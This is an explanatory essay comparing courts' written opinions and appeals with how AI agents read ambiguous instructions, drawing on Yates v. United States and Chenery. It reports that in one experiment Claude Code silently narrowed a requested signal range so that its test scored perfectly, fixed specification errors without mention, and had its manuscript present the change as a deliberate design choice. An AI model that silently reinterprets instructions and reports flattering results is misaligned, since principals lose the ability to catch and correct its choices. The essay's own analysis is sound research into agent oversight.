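# Reasons and appeals for AI agents' readings of instructions, compared with written judicial opinions

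## What is compared: a court's ruling and an AI agent's reading of an instruction

Courts and AI agents both act on words someone else wrote. A judge who applies a statute to a case its drafters did not foresee has to decide what the words mean before ruling. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to act (running code, sending messages, changing files) on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it should carry out. Instructions, like statutes, leave some questions of meaning open, and the agent has to settle them. A court's or agent's reading of a text is the meaning it gives the text when applying it to a situation.

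Courts and AI agents interpret text in very different circumstances. A court usually issues a written opinion, which states its decision and the reasons for it. The losing side can often appeal, asking a higher court to review the decision and reverse it if it is wrong. An agent often produces a reasoning trace (also called its chain of thought), the text that the model generates while working towards an answer or action. But the agent acts within seconds or minutes, usually before anyone has looked at the trace. This difference affects contestability, a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed if the challenge is good. The ability must be practical because a right to object does little for someone who never learns that there was a choice to object to.

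### A fish as a "tangible object"

In August 2007 John Jones, a Florida official, boarded the *Miss Katie*, a fishing boat John Yates was captaining in the Gulf of Mexico, and measured its red grouper. Federal rules at the time required the fish to be at least twenty inches long. Jones found seventy-two shorter ones, put them in crates, cited Yates for a civil violation and told him to leave them in the crates. Four days later, on shore, Jones looked at the crates again and noticed that many of the fish were longer than the ones he had measured. A crew member admitted that Yates had ordered the crew to throw the short fish overboard and replace them with bigger ones.

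Federal prosecutors charged Yates nearly three years later under section 1519 of the criminal code, which Congress had enacted in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after employees of the energy company Enron and its auditor shredded documents while Enron collapsed. The section sets a maximum of twenty years in prison for anyone who destroys "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *Yates v. United States* (2015) describes how the courts interpreted "tangible object". At trial Yates argued that, given the background of Enron, the phrase covered only physical things that store information, such as hard drives. The trial judge refused to acquit him because the appeals court for that region, the Eleventh Circuit, had already read the provision broadly, and its rulings bound the judge. Yates was convicted, and the judge sentenced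 him to thirty days in prison and three years of supervised release. On appeal, the Eleventh Circuit addressed the question in one paragraph, holding that the phrase "unambiguously applies to fish."

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *John L. Yates, Petitioner v. United States*, Yates petitioned the Court in November 2013, with a federal public defender as his lawyer and a request to proceed without paying the fees. The government at first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response in January 2014 and agreed in April to hear one question from the petition. The Court heard argument on 5 November 2014 and reversed the Eleventh Circuit on 25 February 2015. SCOTUSblog's *Yates v. United States* gives the vote as 5–4.

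Five justices agreed that Yates should win, but no more than four agreed on why. Justice Ginsburg wrote the plurality opinion, the leading opinion on the winning side when no opinion has a majority, for herself, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Breyer and Sotomayor. She conceded that a fish "is no doubt an object that is tangible" (quoted in the ABA Journal's *Is a fish a 'tangible object'?*), but argued that context narrows the phrase. The section's title mentions only records, and a neighbouring provision on obstruction would have been unnecessary if the phrase covered every object. She also relied on canons of construction, which are rules of thumb for reading legal texts: a word takes its meaning from the words around it, a general term at the end of a list covers only things like the specific items before it, and no word in a statute should be redundant. Because this was a criminal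 law, any remaining doubt had to be resolved in the defendant's favour. She concluded that a "tangible object" was one "used to record or preserve information".

Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result but for different reasons. He relied on the section's nouns, verbs and title. One of the verb phrases, about making a false entry, is hard to apply to a grouper, and he wrote that the title "points toward filekeeping, not fish." He thought that perhaps none of the three would have been enough alone.

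Justice Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Scalia, Kennedy and Thomas. "A 'tangible object' is an object that's tangible," she wrote, and she went through the plurality's arguments and then Alito's one by one. She thought the canons were for unclear statutes and this one was clear. She also called section 1519 a bad law with excessive penalties, but said judges were free to criticise it, not to rewrite it.

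### "SNR in [7, 50]"

The agents' case comes from physics. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, Inguglia (2026) gave the same written task to two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and compared how they carried it out. The task was to check a program that searches for gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that merging black holes send out. Each agent had to add 100 simulated signals to simulated noise from the Einstein Telescope, a proposed detector, and count how many the program recovered. The program compares each stretch of data with about 3,400 predicted waveforms and computes a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which measures how far a signal stands out from the noise. A signal counted as detected if its SNR was above 8.

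In the first run the signals were unrealistically loud, with an average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 299, and both agents found all of them. For the second run Inguglia asked for more realistic signals, with "SNR in [7, 50]".

In mathematical notation, square brackets mark a range that includes both its ends, so the phrase, read literally, means that the agent should give the signals strengths from 7 to 50. But the detection threshold is 8, and the search will often miss signals with strengths between 7 and 8. The test needs those signals if its purpose is to show where the search begins to fail. Someone who wants to confirm that the search finds everything it should doesn't need them, and might think the 7 is a mistake.

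Codex used the range as written and recovered 99 of 100 signals, missing one that came out at 7.97. Claude Code used a range from 8 to 48 and recovered all 100. Inguglia says that moving the floor to 8 guaranteed this perfect score by construction. That is slightly too strong, since noise can push a signal of strength 8 below the threshold, though Claude Code's weakest signal came out at 9.23. The target strengths printed in Codex's write-up fall on even steps of about 0.43, which would put below 8 only three of the hundred signals, the three that could show the search at its limit.

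Neither agent pointed out that the phrase could be read two ways, and neither asked about it. This is more surprising for Codex, which had reported errors in the first run. In that run, both agents encountered three errors in the specification, including a command option that did not exist. Claude Code fixed all three without mentioning them, while Codex reported each one, patched its code and restarted. A likely explanation is that a nonexistent option produces an error message, while an ambiguous phrase does not.

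Each agent also had to turn its results into a short scientific manuscript, which other language models wrote. Claude Code's manuscript presents the range of 8 to 48 as a deliberate design choice to test the search near its threshold, and reports full efficiency. Codex's manuscript gives a range of about 7 to 50 and discusses the missed signal.

Inguglia calls this kind of change a "silent reinterpretation", an unreported departure from the specified procedure that concerns what an instruction means. He treats the divergence as a finding about how agents interpret instructions, not an error by either of them, and grants that Claude Code's reading was the more conservative one. But elsewhere he writes that the agent pursued a clean validation instead of the goal he had specified. These views are hard to reconcile, because the first depends on the wording being ambiguous and the second on its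 being clear. On either view, the agent should have reported that the 7 was gone.

He acknowledges that the evidence is thin. It consists of one deliberately simple task and two runs, and he reconstructed the agents' behaviour from logs and their self-reports. His suggestion that Claude Code treated the 7 as a human error is an inference, and a single run at the weaker signal strengths cannot show whether it would make the same change again.

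The two cases are more alike than they seem, because in both the words alone support one reading (a fish is tangible, and 7 is the number on the page) and the doubt comes from the context.

### Five points of comparison

| | *Yates v. United States* | "SNR in [7, 50]" |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the reading | Anyone, along with the rival readings | Whoever compares the agent's output with the instruction |
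| Whether reasons are given | Yes, though at very different lengths | None for dropping the 7 |
| When action follows | After the trial court's ruling, before the last appeal | Within the same run, minutes later |
| Who can reverse it | Two higher courts | The principal, by ordering another run |
| Whether it binds later cases | Yes | No |

The contrast is greater than the first row shows. Four justices signed the losing reading in *Yates*, and it is as easy to find as the winning one, so a reader can see which points the Court disagreed about. Claude Code's manuscript prints the range from 8 to 48, and a principal who remembered asking for 7 could catch the change, but a perfect score gives no one a reason to check. Inguglia could also compare the first agent's run with a second agent's, which most principals will not be able to do.

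The courts' reasons in this case fell short of the ideal. The Eleventh Circuit gave only a single paragraph, which was enough to keep the conviction in place for another year and a half. Published reasons may also be incomplete. Kagan wrote that the "real issue" behind the plurality's reading was too much criminal law and too much punishment. The *Harvard Law Review* comment agrees with the plurality's result but argues that it rested on an unstated constitutional concern, whether people had fair notice that their conduct was a crime, which the plurality should have stated openly. Still, both criticisms were possible only because there was an opinion to criticize, whereas Inguglia had to guess at the agents' reasons.

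Courts do worst on timing in *Yates*, which shows that a court's reading can be acted on before the parties have finished contesting it, although people tend to assume otherwise. Yates had already served his thirty days when the Supreme Court ruled, as de Vogue (2015) reported for CNN that day. The Court could clear him of the section 1519 offence, but it could not undo the time served. His second conviction, for destroying property to prevent its seizure, stood because he had not contested it there. The case took seven and a half years from the boarding of the *Miss Katie* to the final ruling, whereas Claude Code finished its second run in about three and a half minutes and Codex in about six. Because the experiment used simulated data, another run could repair any harm from acting first. When an agent has sent an email or deleted a folder on a doubtful reading, the situation is like Yates's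 rather than Inguglia's, because a later correction does not undo the action.

To seek a reversal, Yates could appeal to judges who had no part in the lower court's decision, but he needed a public defender, a fee waiver and a Court willing to hear his case. Inguglia had a much easier route, since he could correct the instruction and run the task again. Only he could do this, because he was the principal, which also made him the judge of any complaint. Someone else with a stake in the result, such as a colleague relying on the efficiency figure, could have appealed only to Inguglia.

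Precedent, an earlier decided case that later decisions must follow or distinguish, bound the trial judge in *Yates* to the broad reading. *Yates* is now a precedent itself, and since 2015 no federal court has been able to count a fish as a tangible object under section 1519. How much further the case reaches is less certain, because the five justices who ruled for Yates split on the reasoning. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS limits the “tangible objects” covered by 18 U.S.C. 1519’s evidence destruction* (2015) describes Alito's reading of the phrase as broader than the plurality's, so there may be objects that his test covers and Ginsburg's leaves out. The agents' readings bound no one. Two agents on the same task read the same words differently, and unless someone writes the answer into the specification, the question will still be open on the next run.

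### Borrowing the methods of courts

The comparison matters because researchers have proposed something close to making agents read instructions more as judges read law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work, which it calls legal alignment, and divides it into three routes: having AI systems comply with the content of law, using legal institutions as a model for governing them, and adapting the methods of legal interpretation to guide how they reason. The third route starts from the observation that developers write rules for their models in ordinary language, with phrases as loose as "uphold fairness" and few worked examples. Lawyers have long interpreted such texts using canons, analogies to decided cases and arguments from a rule's purpose.

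The survey gives the example of an agent that has standing instructions to "respect privacy" but whose user asks it to unmask the owners of anonymous social media accounts. According to the survey, a legally aligned system would interpret the privacy instruction by considering its purpose and how similar cases were decided.

*Yates* shows that interpretive method may not settle a reading by itself. Nine justices had the same canons and the same statute and split 5–4, with Ginsburg and Kagan each finding that the tools favoured her side. Method would not settle how to read the 7 either. An agent that sticks to the text would keep it, and one that reasons from purpose could keep it (to test the search at its limit) or drop it (to confirm that the search detects detectable signals). Interpretive method can discipline a reading and make it easier to argue with, but it does not ensure that the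 principal learns the agent made a choice, or give anyone the power to undo that choice.

Kolt and colleagues count the practice of giving reasons among law's main attractions, and they suggest that regulation could require AI systems to justify their readings of safety-relevant instructions. They also concede that current ways of finding out a model's reasons, including monitoring its chain of thought, are often unreliable. Giving reasons would do more than any other part of the courts' practice to make an agent's readings contestable, but this unreliability makes it one of the hardest parts to copy.

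An AI agent, unlike a court, can usually ask the person who wrote its instruction what it meant. The justices could not put the question about fish to the Congress of 2002, and a later Congress could have answered only by passing another statute. Michael Oxley, one of the two legislators the Act is named after, filed one of the nine briefs that outsiders submitted in *Yates* that July, but he could not speak for everyone who had voted for the text. Inguglia, by contrast, could have settled the question of the 7 in a sentence. Before the first run, Codex had asked its operator whether to execute, summarise or review the specification, and it waited for the answer. Kolt and colleagues point out that agency law, which governs people who act for others, can oblige human agents to ask the principal for clarification.

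The advantage has limits. The principal may be asleep, or the unclear phrase may come from a company that wrote the agent's standing instructions months ago and takes no part in the conversation. The principal may also never have thought about the point, in which case the answer is a new decision rather than a report of what the instruction meant. Even then, a decision the principal makes before the run starts is better than a guess by the agent that is discovered only afterwards, if at all.

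## Setting the standard: what judges' reasons are for, and how far real courts meet it

People who want AI agents to give reasons for their readings of instructions often cite courts as a model. To judge whether an agent meets that standard, we need to know what a court's reasons are for and how often real courts give reasons that serve that purpose.

An American appellate opinion usually sets out the facts, explains how the case reached the court, states the law, applies it and announces a result. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (Schauer, 2009), an introduction to legal reasoning, observes that such opinions dominate legal argument in common-law countries even though courts issue most rulings without one. A written opinion serves at least five purposes, and it can serve one well while failing at another.

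### Five jobs of a written opinion

Having to write an opinion disciplines the judge. Judges sometimes say that a decision "will not write", meaning that they favour an outcome but find no respectable legal argument for it when they try to justify it. A judge can catch a mistake this way only while still free to change the result. Schwartzman argues in *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) that publishing the reasons also improves their quality.

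The losing side needs the opinion for different purposes. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox 2026), a law-review article on whether people have a right to a human decision, reduces what a losing party wants from an explanation to two questions: why is this the decision, and how do I know it is right? The answers help the party challenge the ruling, compare it with what happened to others, and know what to do next time.

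A general account of how a court or a system works answers neither question. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) ask what explanations courts owe litigants when judges use AI. One of their examples is ADELE, a pilot system that analyses case law and predicts outcomes for Italian and Bulgarian judges. It comes with a general description of how it works but cannot explain how it arrived at a particular prediction. They conclude that litigants need that specific explanation. John Yates, for example, needed to know why a grouper counted as a tangible object, and a statement that courts read criminal statutes in context would have been little use to him.

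A higher court needs reasons to review a ruling properly. Given only a result, it can ask whether it would have reached the same one, but it cannot tell whether the judge below misread the statute or overlooked an argument. Scholars disagree about how much this is worth. On the economic view that Metikoš and van Domselaar take from Richard Posner, a legal procedure should minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the procedure, so a full opinion in a small traffic case may cost more than it saves. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a person with the law on his side is entitled to win even if society loses by it, though he did not think anyone had a right to the most accurate procedure possible. Even the economic view supports reasons for AI decisions more than it first appears to, because a widely used system repeats its errors across many people, and the cost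 of small mistakes can add up.

Reasons also commit the court that gives them, because a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. In Schauer's example, a man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. When the California Supreme Court rejected a father's claim that the sand pile under which his son died was an "attractive nuisance" (a hazard that a landowner should expect to draw children in), it explained why sand piles in general do not count. That explanation largely decided the next case about a sand pile. Stronger reasons can outweigh the commitment, but the court then has to explain what is different.

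The same would hold for an agent. Suppose that in Inguglia's experiment, Claude Code had written that it raised the minimum signal strength from 7 to 8 because the search is not meant to detect anything weaker. Inguglia could have predicted what Claude Code would do in the next test, and told it not to.

Finally, an opinion answers the people who argued the case. Lon Fuller, in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), thought that the affected party's right to present proofs and arguments sets adjudication apart from other ways of settling disputes. Without an opinion, he wrote, the parties have to take it on faith that the judge understood them. Schwartzman gives a political argument for the duty to give reasons. Courts decide with the force of society behind them, and on this view, whoever uses that force on people owes them a justification they can understand and assess, whether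 or not they agree with it.

Metikoš and van Domselaar add the view that people's self-respect depends partly on how officials treat them, so a proper hearing has value even when it cannot change the outcome. But they warn that friendly explanations may become "procedural sedatives", which can leave people feeling heard while the error goes uncorrected. An agent would be giving this kind of explanation if it attached the same courteous paragraph to everything it did, without answering anyone.

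### The *Chenery* rule

An opinion written after the decision could still tell the loser something and commit the court, but it could not show that the decision-maker had those reasons when it decided. American law deals with this problem most directly for government agencies.

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court reviewed a Securities and Exchange Commission order that stopped the managers of a utility holding company from benefiting from preferred shares they had bought while the company was reorganising. The Commission said it was applying principles that courts had set for fiduciaries, people who must act in someone else's interest. The Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The Commission also defended the order by citing its own experience of how such reorganisations work. The Court declined to consider this argument because the Commission had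 not relied on it when it made the order, and sent the case back.

Under the *Chenery* rule, a court can uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time. After-the-fact reasons don't count, however good they are. The rule follows from Congress having given the power to decide to the Commission. If a court upheld the order on a better argument, it would be approving a judgment that the Commission might never have made.

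A challenger can win under this rule and still end up with the same result. On its second attempt the Commission reached the same conclusion, this time based on its own experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947. The managers' earlier win had let them argue against the Commission's actual position, but that argument failed.

Courts hold one another to a looser standard. An appeals court can uphold a lower court's judgment on a ground the lower court never mentioned, as the *Chenery* opinion itself says. The usual justification is that a question of law has the same answer whoever decides it, so there is little point in sending back a case with the right result just so the judge can correct the reason.

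An AI agent resembles the Commission more than the lower court, because its principal has left it a choice. A reviewer who thinks of a good reason for that choice still doesn't know whether the agent had one. A justification that the model produces when someone asks about the action a week later doesn't show this either. The principal may be happy with the result and adopt it, but that is a new decision by the principal, and it doesn't establish whether the agent should be trusted with the next one.

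A reason given at the time of a decision can still be a pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce said he had added a citizenship question to the census to help the Justice Department enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and had looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court called the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back. Courts rarely reject a stated reason as pretext, since they normally avoid inquiring into officials' states of mind. The Court could do so here because the record, the material a reviewer may look at, contained more than the Secretary's explanation.

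### Sincere, candid and faithful reasons

The census case raises the question of how honest judges must be when they give their reasons. Schwartzman distinguishes sincerity from candor. A speaker is sincere when she believes what she intends to say, while candor also requires some disclosure. Schwartzman imagines a judge on a panel of three who believes that two legal reasons each justify the result, while his colleagues disagree about the reasons. If he publishes only one reason, he is sincere, but people will differ about whether he is candid.

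A judge can also be sincere but mistaken about what moved her, since, as Schwartzman notes, a person who is wrong about what she "really" believes can still speak sincerely. Good faith therefore doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports the factors that in fact produced the decision.

Some critics dispute even the duty of sincerity, arguing that judges must sometimes set it aside to keep the public's confidence, win compliance with an unpopular ruling or hold a majority together. The last is a practical difficulty on any court where several judges sign one opinion.

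*A Theory of Judicial Candor*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, tries to settle how much candor to demand of judges by separating an obligation from an ideal. Judges are obliged to advance only arguments they believe are valid, to avoid deliberately misleading their readers, and to try to explain how they could think their reasons sufficient. A judge who fails to do this commits a serious wrong. The ideal, which good judges often fall short of, also includes disclosing the moral and policy views that influenced the decision and searching hard for weaknesses in their own argument.

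On this account, a judge who leaves out something that decided the case normally breaches no duty, provided she does not set out to deceive. The essay considers a judge who writes only that the plaintiff wins because of *Marbury v. Madison*, in a case where informed readers would doubt that *Marbury* is relevant. If she believes it, she has been honest in one sense, but her readers learn almost nothing about how she reasoned. Justice Kagan complained in *Yates* that the plurality's "real issue" was excessive punishment. If she was right, the plurality fell short of the ideal but did not necessarily break a rule.

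The essay excuses judges partly because they are fallible and short of time. Lack of time doesn't excuse an agent that can produce a page of text in seconds, but the agent may well be unable to report what led to its choice. A standard for agents should therefore treat disclosure and faithfulness separately. It is reasonable to require an agent to disclose the alternatives it considered, but much harder to know whether its explanation for choosing one is true.

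### Most rulings come without reasons

Schauer reports that the Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions for review in its 2006 term and decided 73 cases with full opinions after argument, fewer than one for every hundred petitions. It denied nearly all the rest without explanation. By convention, a denial expresses no view of the lower court's decision, though newspapers often report it as approval.

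Trial judges rule on objections with a single word, "sustained" or "overruled", and decide most motions without explanation. Juries do not explain their verdicts, and courts typically forbid them to. Schauer thinks much of this is unavoidable, since trials would come to a standstill if judges had to explain each ruling, even orally.

Federal appeals courts do explain many of their decisions, but mostly in "unpublished" opinions. For years, more than four in five of their opinions have been unpublished, according to the annual statistics of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Despite the name, anyone can usually find these opinions online, but the court decides in advance not to treat them as binding in later cases. They are often brief, though they tell the losing party why it lost, at least in outline.

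Emergency orders show what happens when a court gives no reasons for an important ruling. In June 2025, in *Department of Homeland Security v. D.V.D.*, the Supreme Court paused a trial judge's order that had required the government to give people notice, and a chance to object, before deporting them to countries other than their own. The majority did not explain its decision. The trial judge concluded that a later order he had issued, protecting eight men the government was then holding in Djibouti, still stood. The government disagreed and went back to the Court. Ten days after its first ruling, the Court held that the judge could not enforce the later order either. It gave reasons this time, and a few sentences of explanation in June might have made the second ruling unnecessary.

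Three weeks later, in *Trump v. Boyle*, the Court told lower courts that its interim orders should inform their decisions in like cases, although the orders do not finally settle the law. When an order gives no reasons, a lower court is still bound by it but has to guess which cases are alike.

An agent that makes hundreds of small readings in an afternoon cannot write an opinion on each, and the comparison with real courts does not require it to. But people in court usually know when a judge has made a ruling, even an unexplained one. When a judge says "overruled", the lawyer who objected hears the decision and can raise it on appeal. Nobody was in that position when Claude Code made its change from 7 to 8. Courts omit reasons far more often than they fail to tell people that they have ruled, so an agent that gives neither reasons nor notice follows only part of their practice.

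### The realist objection

Even where an opinion exists, it may not describe how the judge decided. The Legal Realists, American lawyers and scholars most active in the 1920s and 1930s, made this their central claim. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge, described deciding by hunch and then looking for law to support the result. Jerome Frank, who also became a judge, thought the hunch came from the judge's personality, politics and reactions to the people in court.

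Karl Llewellyn believed that judges followed rules, but often not the ones in the books. Schauer gives the example of a judge who favours mining companies because they are mining companies, whether the other side is a union or a neighbour with a damaged house. His opinions would never mention this preference, and would cite labour law in the first case and property law in the second.

The objection rests on the factual claim that most disputes that reach a court have respectable legal arguments on both sides. Llewellyn supported this claim with a list of canons of construction in which almost every canon had an opposite, and *Yates* is a good example. But he limited the claim to cases worth fighting over, which excludes questions such as whether "April 15" in the tax code means April 15. Most instructions to an agent are similarly clear, and the realist problem concerns the rest.

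Schauer treats a mild version of realism as mainstream. He thinks many opinions, perhaps most, are not fully candid. He also thinks the conventional wisdom is almost certainly that judges write as if the law had compelled what was really a choice.

### What moved judges in an experiment

The Realists called for research into what actually decides cases. One of them, Underhill Moore, studied whether the official parking rules or other factors, such as the time of day and the type of car, explained parking enforcement in New Haven. Court decisions are harder to study this way, because no two real cases differ in only one respect.

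Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, solved this by creating the variations themselves. They gave about thirty US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in an international war-crimes case, using briefs, a statement of facts and legal materials. They randomly varied whether the precedent the judges received favoured the defendant, and whether personal details with no legal bearing on the appeal made the defendant more or less sympathetic.

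The personal details had a large effect on whether the judges upheld the conviction, and the precedent had no detectable effect. But the judges' written reasons discussed the legal materials and did not mention the defendant's character.

The judges may still have been sincere. Each saw only one version of the case, so none could have noticed that a different defendant would have changed the outcome. A reader of any single opinion could not have noticed either, because the influence appeared only when the researchers compared the groups.

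The experiment had only thirty-odd judges, too few for a precise estimate. The judges were also working with unfamiliar law and a fairly weak precedent, and no colleague or higher court was going to read what they wrote. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2021) addressed the small sample by running a version of the case with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. It also varied the length of the sentence under appeal. The effect of precedent was barely detectable, and the study estimated it to be smaller than the effects of the defendant's attributes and of the sentence under appeal. The effect of precedent was no different among judges in common-law countries, where precedent is supposed to matter most.

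In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the 2016 case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The model followed the precedent and was not swayed by the sympathetic defendant, which was the reverse of what the federal judges had done but similar to how law students had decided in the same experiment. Prompting the model to decide more like the judges made little difference. Their 2026 sequel, *Silicon Formalism*, used another experiment with federal judges, about which state's law governs a car accident, and found that the newer GPT-5 followed the formal law much more consistently than the judges had.

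On this evidence, a model's legal reasons may match its decisions better than a judge's do, at least where the materials point clearly one way. This does not show that models report their reasons faithfully, because the experiments tested only the influences that the researchers thought to vary. A model could be sensitive to others, such as the order of the documents or a word in the prompt. The repetition does show that the method used to study judges also works on models. A researcher can give an agent the same instruction a hundred times with one detail changed, whereas a judge can decide a given case for the first time only once. Researchers use tests of this kind to check whether reasoning traces are faithful.

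### How a reason can constrain without causing

Defenders of written opinions can concede much of what the Realists say about how judges reach decisions. In 1961 the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom distinguished between how a judge reaches a decision and how she justifies it, and held that an opinion offers only the justification. Similarly, a mathematician may guess a theorem and still have to prove it, and others can check the proof without knowing how she guessed the theorem.

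On this view, a stated reason serves its purpose whatever caused the decision. The judge has to find a reason that other lawyers will accept, which rules out results that "will not write", meaning those no acceptable opinion could support. A higher court can then review whether the reason is good law. The reason also applies to later cases, even if the judge does not have the same hunch about them. A judge who favours mining companies will sooner or later hear a case in which a rule he announced goes against one, and he will have to follow the rule or explain why not.

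Zerilli and colleagues, whom Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss, extend the argument to machines. They point out that litigants dispute the facts and reasons in a judgment without ever gaining access to the judge's upbringing or mood, and they consider it a double standard to demand access to a machine's inner workings. On their view, a plausible explanation is enough if people can dispute it.

The defence works for only some of the five jobs. A reason that played no part in the decision can still commit the court, and a higher court can still correct it if it is bad law, but it cannot help anyone discover a hidden influence. If a judge upholds a conviction because she dislikes the defendant and then gives a valid legal reason, an appeal court will find nothing wrong, and a more likeable defendant may go free on the same facts. Metikoš and van Domselaar argue similarly that a litigant given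 an unfaithful explanation of a software decision may put effort into disputing factors that hardly mattered. They ask for explanations that are both specific and faithful, and accept that this may sometimes mean using a simpler and less accurate system.

How much faithfulness matters for an agent depends on what the reviewer wants to know. A principal deciding whether the agent should have deleted a folder can assess the stated reason on its merits. The real cause matters more if the principal is deciding whether to leave the agent in charge of other folders, because the same cause will affect what the agent does next time.

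### Cox's argument about human deciders

Many legal scholars have argued that people should have a human decision-maker in important matters because machines cannot explain themselves. Critics usually reply that human judges are biased, or that the brain is also a black box. Cox rejects the argument too, but assumes a judge who is conscientious, rational and fully aware of her own reasons, and tries to show that even she will often leave out the real ones.

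In Cox's analysis, to demand an explanation is to demand that a description of the features and logic that in fact led to the decision match a justification for accepting it. Cox calls such a match an aligned explanation, which is close to what "faithful" means here. Problems arise when a judge does not know what she ought to do. Even if she knows all the facts, she may be unsure which theory of judging is correct. Cox calls this normative uncertainty.

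The example is an invented case, *Primo v. Turner*. Turner sees an empty self-driving car heading out of control towards a crowded junction. She hacks it to make it swerve right, and it hits Primo, a cyclist. Primo sues, and the judge gives each of two views a probability of one half. Under the first, acting for the public good is no defence against paying damages to someone the defendant used merely as a means of saving others, so Primo should win. Under the second, it is a complete defence, so Turner should win. Under either view, the opposite ruling would be an obvious and serious wrong.

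If the judge has no reason to prefer either theory, it is rational to flip a coin. Suppose Turner wins the flip. The judge could write only that public necessity is a complete defence, or he could add that he settled the matter with a coin because the case was hard. These are different rulings, because a ruling includes its reasons. He does not know which theory is right, but both hold that the case has a clear answer, so the ruling that mentions the coin is the only one he knows to be wrong. A rational judge therefore publishes the legal reason and does not disclose the coin flip.

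Perfect ties are rare, but Cox argues that the result also holds when the judge leans one way, and when she decides by a more respectable method than a coin flip, such as asking which side could better bear the loss. Cox answers the objection that this affects only hard cases by saying that those are the cases people most want explained. In easy cases all the theories agree, so readers can't tell from the opinion which theory the judge is following or what she will do when the theories disagree.

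The argument succeeds against the complaint that machines' stated reasons may not be their real ones, because that complaint applies to good judges too. It does not make a case for machine deciders, as Cox acknowledges. In the second half of the article, Cox argues that building a machine usually means fixing its objectives in advance, which can prevent it from weighing its uncertainty about what it ought to do.

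Cox's rational judge is in some tension with the duties of honesty described earlier, because he states as law a proposition that he thinks has an even chance of being wrong. Schwartzman leaves open how certain a judge must be to count as believing what she says. If an even chance is too little, Cox's judge fails even the minimum that *A Theory of Judicial Candor* sets.

An agent also usually lacks the judge's excuse for silence. A judge who admits he flipped a coin spoils his ruling, because the opinion is part of the ruling and tells later courts what the law is. An agent's note to its principal doesn't have that role. If Claude Code had reported that the lower limit of 7 might be deliberate or a slip, and that it had settled on 8, the admission would not have made its reading worse, and Inguglia could have corrected it. A court also flips the coin only once, because its published reason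 governs the next case like *Primo*, while an agent that records nothing may settle the same doubt differently next time.

### Tests for an agent's reading

The five jobs of an opinion, the *Chenery* rule and the duties of honesty give seven tests for an agent's reasons. Courts meet some of these tests better than others, so each is stated with the level courts reach.

1. The agent works out its reasons while it can still change the reading, and having to state them sometimes does change it. Judges report this experience when an opinion "will not write", though nobody can say how often it happens.
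2. The person affected learns which reading the agent chose, which alternative it passed over and why, in that particular case. Courts often omit the reasons, but they seldom conceal that they have ruled.
3. Someone other than the agent can check the reasons against the instruction, the context and what the agent did. Appeals courts do this with the record of the trial.
4. The reasons are general enough to predict the next similar reading, and the agent either follows them or explains the departure. Published opinions meet this standard, and most federal appeals are decided without one.
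5. When someone objects, the reply deals with the objection that person made. Full opinions usually do this for the main arguments, and one-word rulings do not.
6. The reasons date from the decision, and anything composed later carries a label that says so. American courts enforce this against agencies and excuse one another from it.
7. The agent gives no reason that its own record contradicts, and someone tests whether its stated reasons are faithful by changing one detail at a time. Courts accept the duty not to mislead. Only researchers have put judges through the second part, and the judges did badly.

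## Noticing that an instruction has more than one reading, and saying so

A judge rarely has to discover that a statute has two readings, because the side that would lose under one of them argues for the other. Yates raised the narrow reading of "tangible object", so the Eleventh Circuit could not overlook that reading, though it dealt with it briefly. When one side fails to appear, the court depends on what the judge happens to notice.

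An agent almost always has to find a rival reading unprompted, because it has only the principal's words and nobody who prefers another reading takes part in the run. Finding one comes before the other steps because an agent that sees only one reading has nothing to record, explain or reconsider.

### Ask, state an assumption, or proceed silently

An agent given an unclear instruction can ask the principal what it means, state an assumption and carry on, or make an assumption and carry on without saying so.

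Asking gets the answer from the person most likely to know it, before any work goes wrong, but it interrupts that person. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested language agents that set up engineering design calculations from a written brief. Letting the main agent ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also led to 45 questions about tasks whose briefs were already complete. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, argue that one precise question is worth more than ten vague ones, and they count how many turns of conversation coding agents need to recover a missing detail. OpenAI's GPT5-Coder needed about 1.5 turns on average, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder needed about 2.4.

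An agent that states its assumption can keep working and still let the principal correct it. This works only if the principal reads the statement, and a correction made after the work is done requires at least a second run. Models differ a good deal in how often they state their assumptions. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) profiled 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models tend to do so, while Qwen's and Google's models more often fill the gap without comment. It gives the example of a traveller who relies on public transport and books accommodation from an agent's plan, then discovers that the plan assumes a car. If the agent had stated that assumption at the top of the plan, the traveller could have corrected it before booking.

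An agent need not mention every ambiguity, because every instruction leaves something out and people expect a competent helper to fill in most of it. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests this skill. In one of its examples, a user asks for "Do Not Disturb" to be turned on during a medical appointment, which may call for an exception for emergency contacts that the user never mentioned. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person instructs another in a task, and found that the listeners rarely asked about ambiguous references. They acted on a guess instead, though the ambiguities they left unresolved could make a clarification necessary later. Their partner was still in the conversation to correct mistakes, whereas an agent's principal may be away.

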